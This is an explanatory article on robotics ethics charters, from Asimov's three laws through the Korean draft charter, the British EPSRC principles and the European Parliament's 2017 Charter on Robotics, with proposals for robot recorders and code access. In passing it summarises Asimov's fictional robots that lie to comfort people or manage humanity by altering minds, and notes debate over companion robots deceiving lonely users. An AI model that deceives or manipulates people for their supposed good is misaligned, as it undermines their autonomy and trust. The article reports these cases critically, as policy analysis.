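# Ethical charters for robotics modelled on Asimov's laws, and proposals to open robot code and record robot actions

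## Asimov's laws and what a robotics charter is

A robotics charter is a public statement of principles for robots, or for the people who build, sell and use them. Governments, research councils, professional societies and companies have published such charters since 2007, usually without legal force. Their shared principles are that robots should benefit people and not injure them. A few drafters add that, after an accident, investigators should be able to find out what a robot did and why. Many drafters started by adapting or correcting three rules that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction in the 1940s. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, put Asimov's rules first in his list of principles in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018), partly because so many later drafters were responding directly to them.

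### The three laws and their story

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, a short story for the magazine *Astounding*, set out all three rules together for the first time. The quoted phrases here follow SFE's *Laws of Robotics*, an entry in the online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, through inaction, let one be harmed.
2. It "must obey orders given it by human beings", unless obeying would break the First Law.
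3. It "must protect its own existence", provided that doing so breaks neither of the other two laws.

The laws are numbered in order of priority, so a robot must refuse an order to hurt somebody but must walk into danger if a human tells it to. Asimov said that his editor, John W. Campbell, formulated the laws during a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's earlier robot stories.

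*Runaround* takes place on Mercury, where two engineers, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and radio fixes show him circling the pool. Powell works out that two of the robot's rules are in conflict. Donovan's order drives Speedy towards the pool, but carbon monoxide near it corrodes iron, so the rule of self-preservation drives him away. The order would normally take priority, but Donovan had given it casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened self-preservation in Speedy's model because it was so expensive. Speedy therefore circles the pool at the distance where the two forces balance.

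The engineers first try to push Speedy out of his circle by throwing down oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy retreats, then returns as the gas clears. Powell then walks so far into the sun that he will die without help. The rule against letting a human come to harm outweighs the other two, so Speedy carries him to safety.

In this story, no component of Speedy fails and each law operates as the manufacturer intended, but the combination still nearly kills two people. Asimov needed such conflicts for his plots. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), the information-systems consultant Roger Clarke examines the stories as thought experiments in design and quotes Asimov's remark that there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to keep supplying new stories.

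The other stories show different weaknesses in the laws. A mind-reading robot tells people comforting lies because the First Law forbids hurting them and the truth would be painful. One robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk, another serves the milk, and a man dies, although neither robot knew it was poisoning anyone. In one of the later novels, the robots realise that whoever programs their definition of "human" decides whom the laws protect.

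Asimov later placed a "zeroth" law above the other three. As stated in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), it forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by failing to act, let humanity come to harm. This law overrides the First Law, so a robot could injure one person to save the species. A character in the novel immediately objects that one can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. Clarke adds that the new law gives robots a reason to manage people for their own good, and in the later novels a telepathic robot does so by altering human minds.

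Clarke tried to write down the unstated rules that the stories depend on, such as a ban on building robots that escape the laws, but the list kept growing. He concluded that any real attempt to write such laws would be a political process, and would probably end in a document "couched in fuzzy generalities" that no engineer could program. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, went further, arguing in Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016) that no simple fixed set of moral rules can adequately guide either humans or robots, and that robots will have to learn from feedback, much as children do. His objection is strongest when a machine has to apply the rules alone. Human legal codes also contain many vague words, but courts can interpret them and legislatures can amend them.

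### Whom a rule can address

Clarke also saw the laws as guidelines for people to apply when they design, test, operate and maintain robots. The European Parliament took a similar view in 2017, while some engineers have tried to program the First Law into laboratory robots. To follow the rule "do not harm humans", a robot has to recognise a human, predict an injury and change course in time, whereas a manufacturer has to analyse the hazards, fit guards and brakes, and hold back a product that fails its tests.

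A rule may also specify what must be available after an accident, such as a record of the robot's movements or access to its program, rather than how the robot must behave or what people must do beforehand. Such a rule does not stop the accident itself, but is meant to help people establish the cause, assign responsibility and prevent another accident.

Drafters often mix these addressees in one document, as in several entries in Winfield's list. In 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three replacements for Asimov's laws. The first binds humans, who may not deploy a robot unless people and machine together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The second binds the robot, which must respond to humans "as appropriate for their roles". In 2017, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wrote eight guidelines for its members and a ninth for AI, which must follow the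 other eight if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

Other drafters in the same year focused on evidence of what AI systems do and why. Under one of the Asilomar principles, a list from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. The US policy council of the ACM, a society of computing professionals, called for records of models, algorithms, data and decisions that auditors could examine when someone suspects harm. UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, demanded that AI systems have an "ethical black box", a recorder like those in aircraft.

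How a rule fails depends largely on whom it addresses. A robot cannot obey a rule about humans if its sensors miss the human. Engineers can ignore a rule about their conduct for years if nobody inspects their work. A right to evidence is little use if the manufacturer fits no recorder or withholds the recorded data.

### Beneficence and non-maleficence

The usual terms for two principles come from medical ethics: beneficence, that one should act in other people's interests, and non-maleficence, that one should not harm them. Greek physicians swore to both in a single sentence of the *Hippocratic Oath*. In the translation at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, the doctor promises diets that will benefit the patients and promises to do them "no harm or injustice".

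In 1979 an American national commission on research with human subjects put the duty not to harm and the duty to help under the heading of beneficence. Its text, which the US health department publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, lists two rules under that heading, "do not harm" and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms". The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress separated the duties in a textbook of the same year. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, they argued that ordinary morality treats the duty not to injure as distinct from the duty to help, and as stricter.

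According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, rules against harm give moral grounds for legal bans, whereas failing to help rarely justifies punishment. Some philosophers, including Bernard Gert, hold that helping others is a moral ideal but not an obligation, except in special roles such as a doctor's. Most think people have some obligation to help, at least to rescue a stranger when the risk to themselves is small.

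The first half of Asimov's First Law is a duty of non-maleficence, and its clause about inaction is a duty of rescue, which is a form of beneficence. The duty of rescue demands far more of a robot than ordinary morality demands of a human bystander, because the robot's own survival ranks last. But removing the clause is also unsafe. In one of Asimov's stories, officials remove it because their robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation. A robot without the clause could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then let it fall.

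Charter writers who adopt both principles face an old medical dispute over who decides what benefits a person. A care robot that withholds a second glass of wine may protect its user's health but override the user's choice. The zeroth law breaks with part of the medical tradition because a robot following it may injure one person to benefit others. The Belmont commission cited the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that a researcher should not do this, however great the benefit.

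### From voluntary principles to enforceable law

Principles bind people only as far as someone can enforce them. In *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University define soft law as a programme that creates substantial expectations that governments cannot directly enforce. Hard law is legislation and regulation.

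A charter is voluntary. Anyone can write or endorse one, and a signatory who ignores it usually loses only reputation. A professional code is slightly more binding, because the society that adopts it can reprimand or expel a member. A technical standard sets specific requirements and test methods, such as how hard a robot arm may press against a person and how to measure the pressure. Following it is voluntary unless a customer, an insurer or a legislature requires it. A statute is the most binding of the four, because regulators can impose fines or order a recall and courts can award damages.

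The order is only a rule of thumb. Baker McKenzie's *Is Japan's AI Governance Really Soft* points out that companies face no penalty for failing to comply with the AI law Japan enacted in June 2025. A voluntary standard can constrain a manufacturer more than such a law if every large customer insists on it.

Gutierrez and Marchant's team collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI from the years 2001 to 2019. Most take looser forms. *Soft law 2.0* lists 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles, against 60 standards and 23 professional guidelines or codes of conduct. Only about 30 per cent of the programmes publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. A charter depends on goodwill unless organisations have some incentive to comply. The researchers argue that soft law can still work because organisations comply when doing so brings insurance cover, grant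 money or publication in a leading journal, or when it keeps a stricter law away. Video-game publishers, for example, created their own age ratings to forestall government interference.

### What there is to inspect in a robot

An outsider can check whether a robot followed a rule only if the robot leaves something to examine. Clarke describes a robot as having sensors, a computer, and motors that the computer uses to respond to what the sensors detect. On a delivery robot travelling along a pavement, for example, a camera turns light into a grid of numbers, a laser scanner measures distances, and counters in the wheels track how far the robot has rolled. Software combines these readings to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, then picks the next movement and converts it into a speed for each wheel. As the robot moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats many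 times a second.

Part of this software is source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. One instruction might stop the wheels when the scanner detects an object less than half a metre away. An investigator with access to the code can find that instruction, read the distance and judge whether it was enough.

Recognising a pedestrian is much harder to write out as instructions, so engineers commonly train a model to do it. They supply many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called learned weights, until its answers match the labels. There are often millions or billions of these weights. The model combines them with the numbers from the camera to produce a score for "person". If the score is 0.31 and the source code stops the robot only at scores above 0.5, the robot keeps driving.

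Opening the source code would reveal the threshold of 0.5 but not the reason for the 0.31. A printout of the weights would not explain it either, because no single weight stands for anything like "person in a dark coat". To study the error, an investigator has to rerun the model on the same images and on altered versions of them, which requires both the weights and the images.

The images survive only if the robot stored them. An action history, or log, is a time-stamped record of what a robot sensed, decided and did. For the delivery robot, a useful log would contain the camera frames, the score, the choice to continue and the wheel speeds. Wheel speeds alone would show that the robot did not brake, but not whether it had detected the pedestrian. Somebody also has to decide how long to keep the record, who may read it, how to prevent tampering, and what to do about footage of passers-by.

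Powell faces the same limits when he investigates on Mercury. He has two hours of radio positions for Speedy, which show that the robot is circling but not why. To work out the cause, he presses Donovan to recall the exact words of the order, remembers a line about self-preservation in the manufacturer's notices, and infers the presence of the gas from crystals on the ground.

Four questions therefore apply to any charter, law or recorder for robots. Does it address the machine, the people responsible for it, or whoever holds the evidence? What exactly does it require of them? Who else can check whether they complied? What happened once it was in place?

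## Two early charters: South Korea in 2007 and Britain in 2010

In March 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it would write a Robot Ethics Charter before the end of the year. In September 2010 participants at a meeting held by two British research councils wrote five "principles of robotics". Both groups started from Asimov's laws. The Koreans kept a rule for the robot and added rules for the people around it, while the British wrote rules only for people.

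### The Korean draft

Press accounts of the Korean panel differ on its size and membership. BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007), published on 7 March, described a panel of five experts, including futurists and a science fiction writer. Two months later, Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) reported twelve members and listed scientists, doctors and psychologists. The panel may have grown, or the reporters may have described different groups.

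According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007), the ministry's plans covered ethical limits on development, the conduct of users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. National Geographic en Español also mentioned ethical norms that engineers would program into the robots. The government had commercial reasons to reassure the public. It had named robotics one of ten "growth engines" for the economy, was spending about $80 million a year on research, and predicted a domestic robot in every family by 2020. Reuters reported that the charter would appear online in June 2007 and later in primary-school textbooks.

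The ministry did release a draft that year. 주 (2011), in *지능형 로봇에 대한 안전관리 발전방안*, a Korean journal article on robot safety, summarised its seven chapters. In English they run roughly as follows:

1. **Goal.** The charter affirms human-centred ethical norms so that humans and robots can live and prosper together.
2. **Common principles.** Humans and robots must respect the dignity of each other's lives, as well as the ethics of information and engineering.
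3. **Humans.** People must judge and decide in a good way whenever they make or use robots.
4. **Robots.** A robot, as a friend, helper and companion that obeys human orders, must not injure humans.
5. **Manufacturers.** They must build robots that protect human dignity, and have duties to recycle robots and protect information.
6. **Users.** They must respect robots as friends of humans, and may not illegally modify or abuse them.
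7. **Government.** National and local authorities must take effective measures to carry out the charter.

Most of the material from Asimov is in the fourth chapter, which combines his First Law's ban on injuring people with his Second Law's requirement of obedience. The drafters left out the duty to rescue people and the explicit ranking of the laws. The wording still suggests that a robot should refuse an order to hurt someone, because it states the ban on injury as a rule and mentions obedience only in describing the robot. The drafters replaced Asimov's Third Law, that a robot must protect itself, with a duty on users not to abuse it.

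Newspapers were most interested in this last idea. In The Independent's *Bill of Rights for abused robots*, the Korean roboticist Jong-Hwan Kim argued that robots would have "internal states such as motivation and emotion", so people should treat them as they treat pets. *I, Robot* (2007), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, replied that a machine could be intelligent without any subjective sense of self, in which case people could not wrong it. The draft's second chapter, with its talk of each other's lives, adopts Kim's view without arguing for it.

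A drafter, also named Kim, gave a more practical account to AFP (2007). The main aims were to keep humans in control of robots, prevent illegal use, protect the data that robots gather, and make each machine identifiable and traceable. Kim said military robots would need separate rules because legal liability might be a hurdle for manufacturers. The year before, South Korea had unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun, for eventual use near the border with the North. The charter would therefore have exempted military robots, for which a ban on injuring humans matters most.

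### Why South Korea never adopted it

In 2008 the ministry, by then renamed, held the country's first workshop on robot ethics in Seoul. According to 주, the participants agreed that the government should balance technology and ethics. They did not agree on whether a robot is simply a machine or a new species, whether it can be a moral being, or how a charter would fit with other human norms. They concluded that research and public agreement had to come first, and the ministry postponed the charter to the medium or long term.

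The legislature had meanwhile given the charter a legal basis in the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008). Article 2 defines the charter as a code of conduct for "persons involved in the development, manufacture, and use of intelligent robots". A rule addressed to robots, like the draft's fourth chapter, does not obviously fit that definition. Article 18 says the government "may enact and promulgate" a charter, which leaves writing one optional, but it also requires the government to spread the charter. Article 5 requires the government to cover the charter's implementation in its five-year plans for robots.

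South Korea never wrote a final version of its charter. Article 18 of the act was still in force when the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) took it over in October 2025. On 27 November 2026 Kim Jun, a team leader at the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, told a seminar in Seoul that work on the charter had not got past discussing a draft. The remark comes from *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'* (이, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report on new robot bills.

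Korean engineers and legislators went ahead without the charter. The country issued national safety standards for service robots in 2006 and 2008. In 2010 the government's standards agency translated Asimov's laws into product requirements, which 주 lists. For the First Law, a robot should avoid collisions, keep to a safe speed and have no sharp edges or gaps that could trap a finger. For the Second, it should have controls that are easy to use and an emergency stop that overrides everything else. For the Third, it should survive knocks and falls and be secure against unauthorised users. An inspector can test most of these requirements in a workshop, unlike the draft charter's duty to decide "in a good way".

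The robots act now contains binding rules on safety certification and insurance for outdoor mobile robots, but these leave open some questions that a charter might settle. Residents still complain about delivery robots that meet every legal requirement, according to 이, and there is no accepted rule on whether a person or a robot should board a crowded lift first. For this reason, Kim Jun wants a charter, education and public campaigns alongside new legislation.

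South Korea's wider AI law, which has followed a similar course, took effect on 22 January 2026 and singles out "high-impact" AI by its field of use. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists medical devices and transport among these fields, but not robots as such. Under Article 27 of the law, the government adopted national AI ethics principles in August 2026. 정 (2026), in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*, lists three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles, including safety, responsibility and transparency. The duties fall on suppliers, users, and government and society, not on AI systems.

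The responsibility principle was missing from the first version in May. The science ministry added it after receiving 116 written comments, 최 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*. The principles have no legal force, but ethical standards for particular fields are supposed to build on them, according to *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), from the developers' forum PyTorchKR. A robot charter could be one of those standards. Experts cited by Lee (2026) in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* regard the principles as a broad declaration of values whose effect will depend on practice in each sector.

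South Korea is working on more specific rules. Members of the National Assembly introduced five bills on robots and "physical AI" between June and November 2026. The bills would create accident investigation committees and insurance that compensates victims first, but the detailed criteria are undecided. *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응* (김, 2026) reported in October that the robot institute and other bodies had also begun work on safety guidelines for humanoid robots. The government plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027.

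### The British principles

The British group met at a retreat organised by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. It included roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and people from the arts. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, recalls the retreat in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016). The organisers had not asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. The research council worried that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food.

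The group published its text online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprinted it with only minor corrections. Each principle has a "semi-legal" wording and a plainer one for the public. In substance they are:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, except for national security.
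2. Responsibility lies with people and not with robots. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
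5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group rejected Asimov's laws for several reasons. A robot cannot know all the ways a human might come to harm. It also cannot understand every order, since even people get confused about what instructions mean. Asimov's own characters kept finding loopholes in the laws. Most importantly, the laws treat robots "as if they were people", when the proper subjects of any law are the humans who design and use robots. Boden and colleagues therefore describe their text as rules for robotics, "not robots".

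The first three British principles correct Asimov's three laws in order. The first forbids people to design robots as weapons, replacing Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human, and it omits his duty of rescue. According to the commentary on this principle, a farmer's gun kills pests, and a knife can spread butter or stab someone. Almost any robot could serve as a blunt instrument, so the ban covers only machines designed as weapons.

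The second principle replaces obedience to orders with compliance with the law. Bryson explains that even the notion of obeying implies a moral agent. The commentary gives the example of a care robot that records a vulnerable person all day and sends the data to a hospital. The medical benefit has to be weighed against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, and the hospital should keep the data only for a limited time. That limit could hinder an accident investigator who needs old records.

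The third principle replaces the robot's duty to protect itself with the maker's duty to protect people from the robot. The group considered letting owners build in "self-defence", such as a device that gives thieves an electric shock, but deleted the phrase. It acknowledged that this went further than existing law.

The fourth and fifth principles have no counterpart among Asimov's three laws. The fourth allows a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, which the commentary calls "sometimes desirable", provided that anyone who owns or meets the robot can find out what it really is. This differs slightly from the common summary that a robot must not pass as human. The group worried that once a child or a lonely adult was attached to a companion toy, the manufacturer could invent needs for it that cost the family money. Boden and colleagues suggested a visible barcode or a public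 database of what each robot does, but admitted that this principle was the hardest to word. The Korean draft, by contrast, asks users to respect robots as friends. Chinese rules on identifying humanoid robots later addressed a related concern.

For the fifth principle, the group suggested a register like the one for cars. Bryson points out that when a car smashes into a house, the householder can trace its owner from the number plate even if the car is empty, and says the same should be possible with a robot. The register might cover every robot, or only those that roam outside or work in places like schools and hospitals. It would help an injured person start to find out who was responsible, though responsibility could still be shared, for instance between a designer and a user who had modified the machine.

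The group also agreed on seven messages for fellow researchers:

1. Robots could do immense good, and the group wants to encourage responsible research.
2. Bad practice by a few damages everyone in the field.
3. Dealing with obvious public concerns helps researchers make progress.
4. Roboticists should show that they are committed to the best possible standards.
5. They should work with experts in law, social science, philosophy and the arts.
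6. They should consider whether there are limits to what should be openly available.
7. They should contact journalists who publish mistaken accounts.

The first message was originally the "0th" rule, so beneficence nearly became a principle instead of something the messages only encourage. The sixth message is directly relevant to proposals to open robot code. The participants favoured open-source software in general, but wondered what would happen if "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who run other people's tools, got hold of robots. They did not propose a rule, but asked for help in thinking the question through.

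### Objections to the British principles

The first principle bans robot weapons except for national security, which exempts their most likely buyers. Bryson concedes that the exception may seem to neutralise the rule. She writes that most of those present would have preferred a complete ban, but armies were already using robots as weapons, and opening with a principle everyone knew to be false would have reduced the document's influence. She still thinks it valuable to say that robots must not be weapons in civil society.

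This is a reasonable defence of a compromise, but it depends on a clear line between civil society and national security, which the principle does not draw. In a note added in 2023, Bryson says the text rules out lethal police robots, arguing that police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. The wording does not obviously support that reading. A government could describe a counter-terrorism operation as national security, and police in many countries are also allowed to shoot to protect a bystander, which a robot might do too.

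Another objection is to the word "tool", because a robot that learns, unlike a hammer, may behave in ways that neither its designer nor its owner foresaw. In its commentary, the group accepts that robots may learn and adapt, and asks designers to think ahead in such cases. It also gives responsibilities to users and owners, such as a parent who buys a robot to play with a child. If the robot breaks the law, one or more humans are still responsible.

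That answers who should pay, but it does not make "tool" an accurate description. An owner can be liable for a dog's bite even though a dog is not a tool. The group could drop the word and still argue that people are responsible. That argument would need more detail about cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the robot still learned something dangerous. Boden and colleagues mention compulsory insurance as one possibility. In 2017 the European Parliament considered another, electronic personhood for the most advanced robots.

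Some critics object that the principles rule out robots that are more than ordinary machines. Bryson replies that AI is an artefact by definition, because people make it, and that its makers decide what it will be like. If somebody built a new kind of machine, the transparency principle would require them to tell users so. She also argues that it would be wrong to build a robot that is psychologically a person, since robots are owned and nobody may own a person. This argument addresses what to build, but not how to treat such a robot if a company built one anyway.

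Roboticists who work on companionship object to the fourth principle on practical grounds, because they think a robot may have to deceive lonely people to comfort them. Bryson treats this as a question for experiment. She doubts that deception is necessary, since people already become attached to characters in novels whom they know to be invented. If experiments showed that it was necessary, people could then debate its benefits and harms.

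The principles also mix law with ethics. Under the second, designers should obey existing law, which they must do anyway. The ban on armed self-protection goes beyond the law, as the group noted, and the register would need new legislation. A company cannot easily tell which of the five principles a court would enforce. The group says it never intended "hard-and-fast laws" and wanted to inform debate. Bryson describes the text as policy and would like it to become law, but has not found a way to achieve that. It was, however, included in BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, in 2016.

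### Murphy and Woods on handing over control

Robin Murphy and David Woods called their 2009 replacements for Asimov's laws the "three laws of responsible robotics". Their first law applies to people and machine together, so a hospital that bought well-designed robots but left one nurse to supervise ten of them would not satisfy it. The British principles cover designers and owners in detail but include little about how an organisation staffs and supervises its robots.

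The second law ties a robot's response to each person's role. A hospital robot might take instructions from a nurse, give directions to a visitor and ignore a child who tells it to open the medicine cupboard. Asimov's robots had to obey any human, while the British group dropped the requirement to obey.

The third law, as listed by Robohub, requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this allows control to pass smoothly to a human and does not conflict with the other two laws. For example, an inspection drone that loses its radio link in high wind should be able to stay in the air and then return control to the pilot in a state the pilot can manage. If it switches itself off at the first problem, the pilot gets a falling drone. Neither the Korean draft nor the British principles has a rule about this handover, although the pilot may get the blame for what happens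 during it.

### Addressing the robot or the engineer

Accidents in Korea show the main weakness of a rule addressed to the robot. 주 reports eleven deaths from industrial robots between 2002 and 2009, nine of them in manufacturing. In a typical case, a worker stepped within reach of a running robot to free a jammed part, and its arm crushed the worker against a fixture. The Korean safety agency attributed such accidents to workers' mistakes, missing guards and failure to switch off the power. A rule addressed to an arm that cannot sense people would not have helped these workers, but a fence whose gate cuts the power might have.

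Rules built into a robot matter more when the people responsible for it are far away. A delivery robot meets strangers on the pavement while its manufacturer and owner are elsewhere, so its program has to determine whether it stops. Every copy of the program contains the same rule, and an outsider can test it by putting an obstacle in front of the robot. Checking whether the designers were careful is harder because it requires access to their documents. But someone must first translate "do not injure" into speeds, distances and an emergency stop, as the Korean standards agency did, and this turns the rule into a specification for engineers.

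Addressing rules to people also lets drafters avoid arguing about what a robot is. The Korean workshop could not settle that question, and the ministry has still not issued a charter eighteen years later. The British group declared that robots are tools and had its principles by the end of the meeting, but it left the hardest cases to courts and insurers.

Working out who is responsible is also harder than the fifth principle may suggest. A register would identify a robot's keeper after an accident, but the fault could lie with a programmer, a supplier of training data, or a user who altered the settings. The British principles include no duty to keep the action history that could help an investigator decide who was at fault. The sixth message also does not specify whether anyone outside the company should see the code.

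## The European Parliament's Charter on Robotics of 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament called for a recorder in advanced robots and access to a robot's code after an accident, neither of which is in the British principles. Both proposals appear in the Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a directive on robots. A directive is an EU law that each member state has to carry over into its own law. The resolution itself is not legally binding. It opens with lettered recitals, which give the Parliament's reasons, and continues with numbered paragraphs. An annex describes the law the Parliament wanted and ends with a Charter on Robotics.

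### Asimov's laws as rules for people

Recital T applies Asimov's laws to "the designers, producers and operators of robots", including robots that learn and act autonomously, because the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". A footnote quotes the three laws and the zeroth law.

That reason is too broad, because engineers can program a narrow version of the First Law, such as an instruction to stop an arm when a sensor detects a person, although nobody can write a program that recognises every kind of harm. Directing the laws at people also leaves most of the task of turning them into specific requirements undone. A producer who reads that a robot must protect its own existence still has to decide whether this means a waterproof case or a password. The Korean standards agency had written requirements of that kind in 2010. The European Parliament did not attempt to, and Asimov's name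 does not appear again after the footnote.

For its own ethics the Parliament turned to medicine. The charter's code for engineers has four principles:

1. **Beneficence.** Robots should act in the best interests of humans.
2. **Non-maleficence.** Robots should not harm a human.
3. **Autonomy.** People should be able to make an informed, uncoerced decision about the terms on which they interact with robots.
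4. **Justice.** Society should distribute the benefits of robotics fairly, and homecare and healthcare robots in particular should be affordable.

The code's preamble treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", much as the British group did. Yet the principles of beneficence and non-maleficence are worded as rules for robots. Researchers are supposed to commit to these principles, which presumably means building robots that follow them. The difference matters when a carefully designed robot injures someone because of a rare sensor fault. The robot has harmed a human, but its engineer may have done everything the rest of the code requires. Elsewhere the code accepts that research carries some unavoidable risk, which it says should normally be no greater than the risks of ordinary life.

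The charter's ban on harm omits Asimov's clause about inaction. A robot that watches somebody fall and does nothing would, at most, breach the principle of beneficence.

### The codes and the licences

The code for engineers is voluntary and covers all research and development in robotics. Beyond the four principles, it has eight headings, from fundamental rights to privacy. Engineers must promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. Under "reversibility", a robot should have a model of which of its actions it can undo, and how, so that a user can return to an earlier state. Under "privacy", designers should obtain informed consent before any interaction between a person and a machine. This is feasible in a laboratory but impractical for a delivery robot, which would need consent from every pedestrian it met.

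The preamble also states that funding bodies should request a risk assessment with every robotics research proposal. This may be the provision with the most force, because a funder can refuse funding.

A separate code covers research ethics committees, the panels that review studies involving human participants. They should be independent of the research, and include men and women, lay views, and experts in fields such as ethics and law. Research organisations should monitor approved studies until they finish. If a committee finds researchers behaving unethically, it should consider withdrawing approval, and the researchers should suspend or stop the work.

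The "licence for designers" lists thirteen instructions. Designers should fit obvious kill switches, build in privacy, make robots identifiable as robots, and make a robot's decision steps open to "reconstruction and traceability". They should also obtain a positive opinion from an ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. An outsider could easily check whether the committee gave that opinion before the test. The requirement does not cover a finished product that learns in its owner's home after it is sold.

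The "licence for users" has eight points. Users may expect a robot to perform the tasks it was designed for, but should know that it can misperceive things. They may not collect personal information without explicit consent, or modify a robot so that it works as a weapon. Unlike the British rule, the weapons rule has no exception for national security, although the resolution deals with civil uses of robots. Another point permits people to use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm", though a licence cannot guarantee this.

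The resolution sets no penalty and names no authority that can grant or take away a licence, though the word "licence" suggests one, as with a driving licence. Parltrack, a website that follows EU procedures, lists a committee amendment stating that the recommendations on licences were not binding. The final text omits this statement but contains nothing that would make a licence binding.

### Recorders, source code and a register

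Paragraph 12 proposes that advanced robots should have a "black box" that stores data on every transaction the machine carries out, "including the logic that contributed to its decisions". Under the same paragraph, it should always be possible to give the rationale for any AI-assisted decision that could substantially affect someone's life, and to reduce the system's computations to a form that humans can understand.

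The Parliament did not define "transaction". A delivery robot adjusts its wheels many times a second, and the word could mean each adjustment, each encounter with a pedestrian or each completed delivery. The size and cost of the recorder depend on which meaning applies. Paragraph 12 also does not specify how long the data should be kept or who may read them. Winfield and Jirotka later proposed a design for such a recorder, the ethical black box.

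Under the annex, anyone who has to investigate an accident involving a smart robot should be able to obtain its source code, input data and "construction details". The same access should also help to keep robots working safely. "Input data" could mean the camera images from the moment of the accident or the images that engineers used to train the model. The list doesn't include learned weights, and without them nobody could rerun a model like the delivery robot's pedestrian detector. Investigators could argue that "construction details" covers the weights, but a manufacturer could reply that it means motors and brakes.

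The annex also does not specify who would receive this material. The recipient could be a public investigator, an insurer, a court or the injured person. The choice matters because, according to Recital AH, a victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them under the product liability directive of 1985. A victim whose lawyers cannot see the code may be unable to prove a defect, even if an official investigator has found one.

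The two proposals also differ in formal status. Paragraph 65 asks the Commission for a directive that follows the annex, which includes access to code. The black box appears only in the body of the resolution, where the Parliament "considers" it desirable. The closest equivalent in the annex is the designers' licence, which calls for traceable decisions and advises developing "tracing tools" at the design stage but does not require a recorder.

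Paragraph 38 concerns people who depend on advanced medical devices such as robotic prostheses. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt or discontinues the product, nobody may be able to repair the device or fix its software. The Parliament therefore recommended independent trusted bodies that could take over maintenance and updates. Manufacturers would have to give these bodies full design instructions, including source code, much as publishers deposit books in a national library.

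The deposit scheme is the most practical of the proposals on code. A body that already holds the code does not have to get it from a company that has closed or has something to hide. A deposit also keeps the code out of public view, which partly addresses the British worry about unskilled hackers. However, the manufacturer would need to deposit every update so that the copy matches the version running in the patient's device. The Parliament proposed the scheme only for maintenance, though a deposit would be just as useful for investigating accidents.

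The Parliament also wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots, for categories where it was "relevant and necessary". The Commission was to decide which robots qualified. Like the British register, it would make robots traceable. In one version, the registration number would also link a robot to a compensation fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had paid into the fund and how far the fund limited liability for property damage.

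### Conflicts among the principles

Asimov ranked his laws, which gave a robot at least an order of priority when they conflicted. The charter similarly calls for decisions to follow "a pre-set hierarchy of values", adjusted from case to case, but it doesn't specify the hierarchy. An engineer who finds two principles in conflict therefore has to decide alone which one takes priority.

The privacy and recording provisions conflict. Under the code for engineers, designers "will comply with any requests that any related data be destroyed", while paragraph 12 would require the black box to store every transaction. If a lifting robot drops a patient in a bathroom, the patient may want the footage destroyed, but an investigator may need it to see whether the patient moved or the grip failed. A careless operator could also ask for the data to be destroyed to hide what happened, and the code as written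 does not let the designer refuse either request.

A workable rule would need an exception, such as a sealed copy that only an investigator may open and that the operator deletes after a fixed period. Designers could also store less personal data, for example by recording distances and forces instead of video, but the investigator would then learn less about what the robot's cameras detected. The user licence complicates this further by asking people to turn off video monitors during intimate procedures, which are some of the times a care robot is most likely to be touching someone.

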